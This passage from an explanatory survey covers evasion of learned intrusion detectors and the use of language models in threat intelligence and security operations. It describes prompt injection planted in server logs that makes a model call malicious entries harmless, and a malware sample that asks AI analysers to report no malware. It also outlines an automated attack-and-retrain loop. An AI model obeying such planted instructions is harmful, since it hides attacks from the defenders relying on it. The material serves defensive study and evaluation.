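Some designs make a high false alarm rate almost certain. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder to recheck traffic that a first group of models has passed. It sets the autoencoder's threshold so that 95 per cent of the flows in the validation data fall below it. If those flows are all harmless, the autoencoder will flag about 5 per cent of harmless traffic, or 50,000 records a day on Axelsson's network.

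Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described the wider problem in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning was succeeding in other fields, but few organisations used it to detect unusual network traffic, despite a great deal of published research. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that mistakes are much more serious in intrusion detection. An online shop loses little if it recommends the wrong book, whereas an analyst may spend an hour on a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Traffic also varies so much between networks, and from hour to hour, that a model of normal behaviour built from laboratory traffic may fit an office network badly. When a detector flags a flow as unusual, the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack.

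They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. That weakens the main argument for preferring it to signatures. They advised giving a detector a narrow task and finding out what it has learned, and they considered the lack of suitable public data the biggest obstacle to sound testing.

The data sets used for intrusion detection still have problems. Liu and colleagues write that they are often limited, outdated or collected in restricted environments. elShehaby and Matrawy used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and agree with earlier researchers that its features and labels have faults. Raj and colleagues included each flow's identifier and timestamp among their features. Laboratories often run each kind of attack at a set time, so a model with access to timestamps may learn when the attacks happened instead of what they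 look like. This could account for some of the 99.98 per cent.

### Evading a detector with two features

A small invented detector shows what an attacker has to do to get past a learned model. It calculates the score 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the number of machines a sender contacts each second and x₂ is the number of kilobytes it sends to each. It raises an alarm if the score is above 5. A hostile program searching the network for weak machines contacts three a second and sends two kilobytes to each, so its score is 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, which raises an alarm.

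To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to lower the score by 3. If both features can change freely, the smallest sufficient change is the distance from the point (3, 2) to the boundary:

(8 − 5) / √(2² + 1²) = 3/√5 ≈ 1.34

This change moves the flow to (1.8, 1.4), where the score is exactly 5 and the detector stays silent.

Suppose the program has to contact three machines a second to finish in time, so only x₂ can change. The attacker would need x₂ = −1, but no program can send a negative amount of data. Even at x₂ = 0 the score is 6, so evasion fails. An attacker with more time could contact 1.5 machines a second and leave x₂ unchanged. The score would then be 5, but the search would take twice as long.

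The possible values of x₁ and x₂ make up the detector's *feature space*. The *problem space* is the traffic an attacker can actually send. A change of length 1.34 in feature space always defeats this detector, but that doesn't show whether any useful attack traffic has the changed features.

Real detectors use many more features, which gives an attacker more numbers to change but also more constraints. elShehaby and Matrawy note that detectors often count the data a target sends back, which the attacker doesn't control. Some features, such as protocol numbers, can take only certain values. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, add that changing one feature may affect others. In the example, a slower search would also last longer, so a detector that measured duration might give it a higher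 score. The altered traffic must also obey network protocols and still do harm. Few studies check whether it does, according to elShehaby and Matrawy.

### Tests that find detectors fragile

Several studies from 2026 nonetheless report large losses when researchers alter a detector's inputs. Raj and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Alatawi (2026) tried eight attacks on fifteen detectors in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*. Soltani and colleagues changed only the features they thought an attacker could alter. elShehaby and Matrawy attacked three models in their revised paper and about 2,200 configurations in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026).

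In the table, the F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks that the detector catches.

| Study | Data set | Attacker's knowledge | Changes made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | ACI-IoT-2023 | Complete for the neural networks; the attack on the forest came from one of them | Up to 0.01 standard deviations per feature | Forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27%; one network kept 95.5% |
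| Alatawi | NF-UQ-NIDS | A substitute model, not the target | Set by each of the eight attacks | On average, 41% of altered attack samples passed as normal |
| Soltani and colleagues | NSL-KDD | Training data and similar models | Changeable features only | F1 fell by 14 to 21 points for three models, and by less than 1 for another |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, first paper | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Complete | Features of all test flows, hostile and harmless | Support vector machine's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 15.0% |
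| elShehaby and Matrawy, second paper | Corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Complete | Up to 0.5 standard deviations per feature | Under 30% of altered flows fooled a small network |

The random forest's 73-point drop is striking because Raj and colleagues had designed the attack for a different model. They attribute the drop to the sharp thresholds in decision trees, which a flow can cross after a tiny change. But a change of 0.01 standard deviations can be large for some flows. If the standard deviation of flow durations is 10 seconds, the attack can subtract 0.1 seconds, which would give a 0.02-second flow an impossible negative duration. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that changes in feature space may not match any possible packets. The drop therefore measures the model's sensitivity, and the share of real attacks that would get through could be much smaller.

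The damage also depends on the kind of attack being detected. Raj and colleagues found that F1 scores fell by as much as 78 per cent for reconnaissance, in which an intruder looks for weak points, but by only 0.04 per cent for password guessing under similar conditions. An average over all attacks hides this difference, which matters to a company that relies on the detector for early warning.

A detector can lose much of its accuracy and still catch most attacks. In the first paper by elShehaby and Matrawy, the strongest attack cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 99.7 to 58.4 per cent, but the network still caught 92 per cent of the hostile flows. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, because the researchers had altered the harmless flows too. An outside attacker usually can't alter other people's traffic. The support vector machine, however, missed every hostile flow.

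Soltani and colleagues tested more realistic attacks that leave some features unchanged, and their results suggest that such limits don't make a detector safe. These figures call for caution, though, because several models scored higher under the simpler of the two attacks than on unmodified traffic. For example, the F1 score of the model that best resisted the other attack rose from 77.1 to 83.6. An attack should not improve a detector, so the altered and unaltered test sets probably differ in other ways.

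The defences in these studies also look better than the evidence warrants. Alatawi combined several models and used adversarial training, which cut the share of altered samples that succeeded from 41 to 3 per cent on average. But the attacks targeted the substitute model, not the new defence. Given the earlier record of broken defences, an attack adapted to that defence might succeed far more often.

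In their second paper, elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a small network with one hidden layer and about 30 features. Its F1 score on unaltered traffic was above 0.99, and it resisted attacks better than deeper networks that had gone through adversarial training. They attribute part of this to *gradient masking*, which hides the slope and made several image defences look strong until Athalye and colleagues broke them. The small network may really be more robust, since an attacker has fewer features to change, but a test with attacks that don't need the slope would be more convincing.

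### Why some researchers call evasion impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy defeated a detector completely in one of their own tests and still call evasion impractical. These positions are compatible. The test shows what happens if an attacker knows the model and can set its features directly, and they doubt that an outsider can do either. Organisations rarely publish the features that their detectors use, and a detector sends its alarms to the security team, so an attacker can't easily learn which attempts worked.

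They count an attack as practical only if it changes real traffic without inside knowledge of the model, and the traffic remains valid and harmful. In research published since 2022, they found three approaches that come close to meeting these conditions. The simplest is to add random data to packets. It requires no knowledge of the detector, but its effects vary from model to model, and it can make an attack easier to spot.

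In a second approach, the attacker looks for indirect signs of how the detector is responding, such as response times and processor use. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reports that this method evades detection with little interaction. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that the same signals change with the load on the network and that collecting them takes long enough for someone to notice.

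The last approach is to train a substitute detector and design traffic that gets past it. Debicha and colleagues tried this in 2023 with traffic from botnets, groups of machines an attacker has taken over. They changed only the duration of flows and the number of packets and bytes, all of which the attacker controls. elShehaby and Matrawy object that the attacker in this test had half of the real detector's training data.

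They also tested whether regular retraining would leave attackers with outdated knowledge. They retrained three detectors daily on a mix of old and new traffic, then attacked them using information about the model that was current, one day old or two days old. The table gives the detectors' accuracy under the strongest attack tested.

| Model | Before the attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
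|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

Retraining helped a lot, even without examples of the attacks. But the ordinary neural network still missed about 14 per cent of the altered attacks after two days, though it had missed none before the attack. The experiment also didn't test an attacker who updates the attack as often as the owner updates the model. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference against random changes, which don't depend on knowledge of the model. Retraining also risks poisoning.

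The two groups of studies disagree mostly because they rest on different assumptions about access. Researchers who test in feature space assume that the attacker can already turn numbers into traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy assume that this is hard and that the attacker gets no feedback. Their argument is strongest for a detector that an organisation has built for itself, and weaker for a commercial product, which an attacker may be able to buy and test attacks on in private. elShehaby and Matrawy answer that customers configure such products differently, but this helps less if every customer receives the same model.

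Some results also suggest that an attacker needs less knowledge than elShehaby and Matrawy think. Alatawi's attacks often worked on models they hadn't targeted, although every detector used the same kind of features. Han and others, cited by Soltani and colleagues, changed the traffic itself and evaded detectors in more than 97 per cent of cases without complete knowledge of them. A defence reduced this to 50 per cent. These were laboratory tests, but they weaken the claim that the difficulty of turning changed features into traffic usually stops an attacker.

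### What attackers do to deployed systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence outside the laboratory. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, in which an attacker had used gradients (the slopes that many published attacks follow) or the kind of altered inputs that researchers study.

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a phishing detector that a security company used to identify fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of the pages that they analysed were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, they found tricks that fraudsters had known for decades. Real attackers had therefore confused a learned detector without using sophisticated methods.

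This evidence is weaker on whether attackers ever use such methods. Incident collections depend largely on published reports, and a victim may never learn why a detector missed an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question in their title in 2023 with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their search predates today's AI agents, which can automate some of the work of refining an attack.

An attacker who can use trial and error doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries small random changes to a file and keeps the best result. Gradients make this search more efficient by identifying the most promising changes. Feedback matters more, because without it the attacker can't tell which change was best.

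A 2019 bypass of a commercial malware detector shows how useful feedback can be. Researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber studied a Cylance product that used a learned model to judge whether a file was malicious. They found that the model gave too much weight to signs of one harmless program. They added material from that program to 384 malicious samples, and nearly nine in ten got past the detector with the malware still working. Cylance's owner, BlackBerry, acknowledged the weakness and changed the product.

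The Cylance case is only partly relevant to intrusion detection. The researchers could examine the product at leisure, and a file often has room for extra material that never runs. Attackers have less freedom to alter network traffic, and they get less feedback from a network detector. But the case shows that a deployed model can have a single weakness that many different attacks can exploit. Finding the weakness took skill, but reusing it would have taken very little, so one discovery could have helped many attackers adapt at once.

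Companies can make such a weakness less useful to attackers by not relying on a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's system for detecting spam, in which several layers combine learned models with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including repeated attempts to probe the system, and relatively few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The final decision also comes after a delay, which makes it harder for a spammer to work out why an attempt failed. An attacker has to get past every layer, so defeating one model in a test reveals little about how hard it is to defeat the whole system.

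Researchers have seldom measured how much money and time these attacks take. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included people's time. Counting an attacker's queries is a poor substitute. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal who is short of time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

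### Attacks caught with and without a detector

The benefit of a detector and the cost of evasion can both be expressed as a number of attacks caught. Let b be the share of attacks that a company's other defences catch. The detector catches a share d of the remaining attacks if the attackers ignore it, and a smaller share e if they adapt to it. If a share a of attackers adapt, the total share of attacks caught is:

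b + (1 − b) × [(1 − a) × d + a × e]

Without the detector, the share is b. The detector therefore never reduces the number of attacks caught as long as the other defences stay as good as before. Evasion can at most cancel the detector's benefit. The detector can cause a loss if staff trust it too much or spend so long on false alarms that they neglect other work.

The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 attacks. Other defences catch 600. The detector catches half of the remaining attacks if the attackers don't adapt and a tenth if they do. In the last column, the detector distracts the staff so much that the other defences catch only 450, while the detector's catch rates stay the same.

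| Attackers who adapt | Caught without detector | Caught with detector, other defences unchanged | Caught with detector, other defences weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 800 | 725 |
| 25% | 600 | 760 | 670 |
| 50% | 600 | 720 | 615 |
| 75% | 600 | 680 | 560 |
| 100% | 600 | 640 | 505 |

The detector is useful even if every attacker adapts, as long as the other defences are unchanged. If those defences are weakened, it does more harm than good once about 57 per cent of attackers adapt. Attackers could also try to weaken them. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker may make harmless traffic look malicious, which would give the staff more false alarms to check.

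The comparison counts all attacks equally, which probably makes the detector look better than it is. Attackers who adapt to the detector are likely to be more skilled and to choose more valuable targets, so it could stop many minor break-ins and still miss the few that cause most of the damage. The comparison also leaves out what the company pays for the detector and for the people who check its alarms. Spending that money on something else might catch more attacks.

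None of the studies described here gives enough figures to apply the formula to a real company. The laboratory tests give high values for d, but they use public data sets and include attacks that other defences might also have caught. Reported values of e range from zero to nearly d, depending mainly on what the attacker is allowed to know and change. Apruzzese and colleagues give reasons to think that a is small for gradient-based attacks, but many more attackers may use simple tricks. The effect of a learned detector on the rest of a security team's work is also unknown.

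The evidence so far suggests that false alarms are a more immediate threat to a detector's value than sophisticated evasion. A false alarm rate that looks excellent in a paper can overwhelm a small team with alerts, even when no attacker is trying to evade the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that research based on unrealistic attacks leads to expensive defences that real detectors may not need. Better data and tests on working networks may therefore help intrusion detection more than another defence against attacks in feature space.

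A company can measure some of the missing figures itself. It can run a new detector alongside its existing tools for a few months, without acting on the alarms, and count how many alarms are false and how many reveal something the other tools missed. To get rough values for d and e, it can then hire testers to attack the network, first without knowledge of the detector and later with a copy of it. The share of attackers who adapt is harder to estimate because a successful evasion triggers no alarm.

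## Whether AI can be trusted with threat intelligence

When a detector raises an alarm, an analyst has to work out what it means. An unfamiliar web address in the traffic might belong to a criminal group or to a new software supplier. To decide, the analyst can use *threat intelligence*, which is collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Much of it is ordinary prose, which a language model can read far faster than a person. But the model may misread the text, some of which may come from attackers.

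### From raw reports to shared warnings

The work has five steps, and language models can help with each:

1. *Collecting.* Analysts gather security companies' reports, news, vulnerability databases, posts on criminal forums and their own logs. A model can pick out the relevant items.
2. *Extracting.* Analysts look for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a malicious web address or a file's digital fingerprint. They also match the attacker's methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. A model can turn a long report into a structured list of both. In a survey of 18 practitioners for *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), 13 called extracting indicators from noisy data a recurring challenge, and ten said the same of matching behaviour to standard techniques.
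3. *Linking.* Analysts compare the findings with earlier campaigns to see which known group may be responsible. A model can search a library of old reports and base its answer on the passages it finds.
4. *Ranking alerts.* Analysts check whether the indicators appear in their own network and decide which alerts deserve attention. An AI agent can look up an address, find the device that contacted it and draft a report.
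5. *Sharing.* Analysts publish their findings as a feed in a standard format such as STIX, and other organisations' software imports it. A model can write the summary or convert prose into the format.

Analysts' everyday use has been more modest than this list suggests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. The most common purpose was to understand a command (31 per cent), followed by writing and editing (22 per cent). *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 uses, identified in interviews with 25 practitioners who had used language models.

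### How much time analysts save

The largest measured gain comes from a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups to classify queues of 25 emails. One group worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the third received the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know that AI was involved.

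Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. Microsoft's larger internal tests suggest that the agent catches about 80 per cent of malicious emails and that about 80 per cent of its warnings are right. At that accuracy, the gain falls to about five times. The estimate also assumes that analysts don't read the emails the agent classifies as harmless, which is how the product works. Skipping those emails accounts for 78 per cent of the gain.

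In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant in a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an agent that gathered evidence from the centre's tools and drafted a report on each alert. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 alerts. The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50 per cent of their time.

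The time saving is uncertain because it rests on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without AI. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, and three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts. The centre's managers offered the agent only to experienced staff, who were more likely to notice mistakes, so a less experienced team might save as much time but make more errors.

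*Revealing the True Indicators* (2025) tested a narrower task, labelling the indicators in threat reports. Analysts who saw an AI tool's labels and reasons spent 43 per cent less time on each report. The tool alone did about as well as junior analysts, and junior analysts who used it did better than the tool.

Saving time with AI doesn't always save money, because companies also pay for the model and for checking and correcting its work. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, simulated these costs for security operations centres and found that most arrangements would lose money. The profitable ones accessed highly accurate models over the internet and had low set-up costs. These results come from a simulation with uncertain inputs rather than from companies' accounts, but they show why accuracy matters even to a company that cares only about cost.

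### How accurately models read threat reports

CTIBench, a test from 2024, was an early attempt to measure this accuracy. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), it includes four tasks: finding the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, rating its severity, identifying attack techniques in a report and naming the responsible group. *CTIConnect* (2025) criticises CTIBench for covering only a few models and making them answer from memory, whereas an analyst would look things up. Its own test lets models consult outside sources. Another successor, AthenaBench, keeps adding questions from live databases, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

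*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows an analyst's workflow. Models judge the relevance of 488 articles, search for more information starting from 55 web addresses, and draft a report, which experts assess for accuracy and usefulness. A review of the field, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), concludes from this work that good scores on structured tests don't predict good performance on open-ended analysis.

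Models often find more threat information than older tools, but much of what they report is wrong. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) compared a system based on a language model with an older extraction tool on 105 reports that experts had labelled. The new system found 74.4 per cent of the attackers' tactics, against 45.9 per cent for the older tool. But only 50.9 per cent of the tactics it listed were correct, hardly better than the older tool's 46.7 per cent.

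The best-known sceptical study is *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025). Earlier tests had reported high accuracy on single sentences or short paragraphs. Mezzi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract four kinds of information from 350 complete reports averaging 3,009 words. The table gives the range of results across the three models when they received no examples to learn from.

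| Information | Share of the model's answers that were right | Share of the correct answers that the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of entry | 53–68% | 74–83% |

Mezzi and colleagues attribute many errors to the other material in a full report. For example, a report on one group may mention what a second group did years earlier, and a model can confuse the two. Further training on similar reports usually made the models worse at naming the group, although it greatly improved Gemini's results on methods of entry.

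The evidence for inconsistency is weaker than the study's title suggests. Mezzi and colleagues asked each model the same questions ten times, with settings that minimise random variation. The intervals they calculated for the average scores were at most 2 percentage points wide for extraction and 6 points for questions answered from memory. Individual answers could still change while the average stayed stable, for example if a model missed one vulnerability in one run and a different one in the next.

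Overconfidence matters because a company can't check every answer, so it may want software to accept those in which the model is confident. Mezzi and colleagues measured the *expected calibration error*, which compares confidence with accuracy. The calculation sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × | accuracy_g − confidence_g |

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total. If a model is 90 per cent confident in 100 answers and 70 are right, the error is 0.20. GPT-4o, the only model for which this calculation was possible, had an error of 0.28 for vulnerabilities and 0.16 for groups. A company that automatically accepted its confident answers could therefore let through many more mistakes than it expected. But the formula measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so these numbers alone don't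 show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

The study has two larger limits. It gives no results for human analysts on the same reports, and people also make mistakes with long documents. Its models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at many other tasks, so its error rates are a poor guide to those a company would see today. But newer models may still have some of the same difficulty. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the main obstacle is the source material, which is scattered, changes quickly and often comes from many contributors. Even a better model can't extract a fact that no source has yet established. Meng and colleagues also report that defences aimed at particular kinds of failure reduced them significantly, so research can reduce the problem.

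### False reports in shared feeds

All these tests assume that the reports are genuine. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* how easily an attacker could fake them. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. They then gave it the first sentences of real texts and had it write false continuations.

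Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged whether 56 texts were genuine; half were fake. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79 per cent) and 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74 per cent), so 47.5 per cent of their judgements were correct, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.) The result shows that experts can't rely on style to recognise a fake, but the test favoured the forger because the participants weren't allowed to look anything up. An analyst at work could have checked within a minute which country a group came from.

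Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake text about the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds to a system that extracts facts and stores them in a database. The system added the invented attack methods to the genuine ones, and a later search returned both. They kept the fakes on their own machines, so the demonstration did not affect any public feed.

Attackers have shown interest in the sources that defenders share. Ranade and colleagues cite Google's discovery in January 2021 that government-backed attackers had created fake accounts and blog posts to target security researchers. They also describe a case, documented by the security company McAfee, in which someone made many altered versions of a piece of ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays. The altered files were uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and their scan results. Several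 detection systems that drew on VirusTotal then classified the files as that ransomware. No language model was involved, but someone could use one to write false reports and add them to shared sources in the same way.

A false report in a shared threat intelligence feed can mislead every subscriber, whereas an evaded intrusion detector misses an attack on only one network. If a feed has 2,000 subscribers and 5 per cent of them import its contents without checking, 100 organisations will import a false entry unchecked. It might lead them to ignore the attacker's web address or block a harmless supplier. An evasion trick can also work against many customers of the same product, as the Cylance case showed, but the attacker still has to use it against each one, whereas a shared feed distributes the false entry to all its subscribers.

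Sharing also helps correct errors, because one subscriber who notices a false report can warn the rest. The harm a false report does therefore depends on how fast the correction arrives and on what subscribers' software has already done in response to the report.

### Instructions addressed to an AI analyst

An attacker can also reach a defender's language model through server logs, without getting a report published. Servers routinely record parts of what visitors send them, such as the address they requested or the username they tried. A hostile visitor can use these fields for prompt injection against a model that later reads the log, for example by including instructions to dismiss the attack as harmless.

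In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They created artificial log entries, planted instructions in the malicious ones and asked the model to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted instructions counted as successful if the model called the malicious entry harmless, left out or played down the malicious activity, or advised doing nothing.

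Bluntly telling the model to ignore its instructions never worked in the classification test, but pretending to be a member of the security team did, and so did imitating the log's structure to make a false conclusion look official. The table gives the share of 120 malicious entries on which each attack succeeded. The last column averages all four kinds of attack over all three tasks.

| Defence | False authority, classifying | Imitated structure, summarising | Imitated structure, recommending | Average |
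|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Marking log text as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marking and filtering suspicious words | 22% | 27% | 8% | 13.2% |
| Marking and allowing only fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 10% | 11.8% |

The defence with the lowest average was not the best against any of these three attacks. The average includes two kinds of attack that hardly ever worked, which a real attacker would stop using. Summaries were especially vulnerable because a model can mislead its reader by leaving out the important part, without saying that an entry is harmless.

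These were single attempts against one older model, so they don't show how a current model would perform or how much an attacker could gain by adapting the attack. Newer models resist prompt injection better in developers' own tests. The isolation designs described earlier could also stop hidden text from triggering an action, though they couldn't correct a false summary.

At least one malware author has tried to manipulate AI systems that analyse code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a request for any AI system examining the code to drop its task and report that it had found no malware. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, continued their analysis anyway. The program looked unfinished, and Check Point Research could only guess at the author's motives. The case shows that attackers are aware of AI malware analysis,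 but it is not evidence that they can reliably deceive it.

### How well source checks work

A defender can judge a report by its source rather than its content. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method that Google originally used to rank web pages. The system gives a document a high score if later documents build on it, especially if those documents also have high scores. It then adjusts the score for the document's age and its authors' record. When someone asks a question, the system finds passages on the subject and keeps the half with the highest scores.

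On a general set of questions with planted false answers, this raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent in most cases. The evidence for threat intelligence is much thinner. One test used about 300 excerpts and five questions about known groups. The system answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false documents. In another example, an attacker published a blog post that described a web address as harmless before using it in an attack. The model repeated the claim without the scores, but said it didn't know when it had them.

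This method's weakness is that a genuine discovery also starts without supporting documents. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often their system would suppress honest new reports. In threat intelligence the first report of an attack is often the most valuable, so a filter that suppresses new information can do real damage. The researchers also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the scores. An attacker who does could invent authors who cite one another, and the record of other defences gives little reason to assume that nobody will.

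Confirmation from a second source helps only if the sources are independent. If each of two feeds has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a particular false report, and the chances are independent, both will carry it 0.25 per cent of the time. If the second feed copies the first, the chance stays at 5 per cent. In the VirusTotal case, several detection systems agreed because they had used the same data. Counting sources can also fail. For one question that Jia and colleagues tested, only one retrieved article was genuine, so a majority vote would have chosen the false answer.

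### How well human review works

Companies often rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Bono's trial is the best test of whether people do catch them, because he deliberately gave some emails the wrong verdict and a plausible reason for it. The table compares the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with those who worked without the agent.

| Email and verdict | Analysts' response | With verdicts | Without AI |
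|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly flagged | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. The last row matters most for security, because analysts who had read that a malicious email was harmless missed it almost three times as often as those who had formed their own opinion. An attacker who fools the agent therefore also makes the analyst checking its work more likely to miss the attack.

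Bono's figures suggest that having people review the emails the agent clears would help when the agent is imperfect, although he concludes that there is little point because they will mostly agree with it. Suppose the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails. Analysts who read only those 80 would identify about 70 as malicious. If they also read the cleared emails and saw the agent's verdicts, they would find about 11 of the other 20. If they didn't see the verdicts, and did as well as the group without AI, they would find about 17.

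Hiding the verdicts leads to more false alarms. The group without AI called 35 per cent of the correctly cleared emails malicious, compared with 14 per cent for the group that saw the verdicts. Having analysts read every email would also remove most of the time saved. As a compromise, a company could have analysts judge a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts. This would catch few attacks, but it would let the company estimate how many the agent was missing.

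At the university, analysts were willing to overrule the AI. They kept at least part of the agent's text on 98 of the 108 alerts but its verdict on only 72. Of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless, often because they had knowledge of the university that the agent lacked. In seven cases, the agent reported an attack but the analysts found none. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the agent, which mistook malware mentioned in an alert's background notes for malware on the computer. Nobody independently checked the other verdicts, so the study doesn't show how often the analysts were right.

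Evidence they could check quickly persuaded these analysts to use the agent. In the first four weeks they tried it on only three alerts, partly because they had to repeat its searches to be sure that it hadn't made up the results. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Use rose sharply, and the analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90 per cent of later reports. The model could write only text, so it couldn't have invented the pictures. But a screenshot proves only that a service returned a certain result, which could still be false if an attacker had planted false information in that service.

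## Whether AI that does research helps defenders or attackers more

AI assistants in a security operations centre speed up work that analysts already do. Some developers have also begun to automate AI security research. In *automated research*, AI agents propose attacks or defences, run the experiments and keep what works, with little human help. This could reduce AI's weaknesses faster than human researchers have, but attackers can automate their research too.

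### How developers automate attack and repair

To harden an AI agent automatically, developers run a loop with four steps:

1. *Attack.* An attacking model writes planted instructions and tries them on the target model in many practice tasks.
2. *Keep.* A program checks whether the target carried out each planted instruction and saves the texts that worked.
3. *Retrain.* The developers train the target on the saved attacks until it ignores them and finishes the user's task.
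4. *Repeat.* The attacking model starts again on the retrained target.

This is a form of adversarial training in which a model searches for the damaging inputs. The attacking model usually learns by reinforcement. It writes a group of texts for each task, and each text scores r = 1 if it works and r = 0 if it fails. The training program then compares each text with its group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. The program makes texts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight texts work, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

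The formula gives a new trick no more credit than one the model has already used a thousand times, so the model can keep earning rewards by repeating a trick that works.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested whether collecting more working attacks produces a better defence. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

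The researchers then retrained the model on each collection in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks under attack and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without doing the attacker's task. With imitation, it learned to repeat the actions it had taken when there was no attack. They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Finally, they attacked the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three methods that were not used in training. One used fixed texts, and the other two adapted their texts in up to 250 tries per task. The table gives the share of tasks on which the most successful of the three methods worked. Its last column shows the results for attacks collected with the researchers' own tool, part of a system called PIPETTE.

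| Model | Measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Working attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hijacked after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 8B | Working attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
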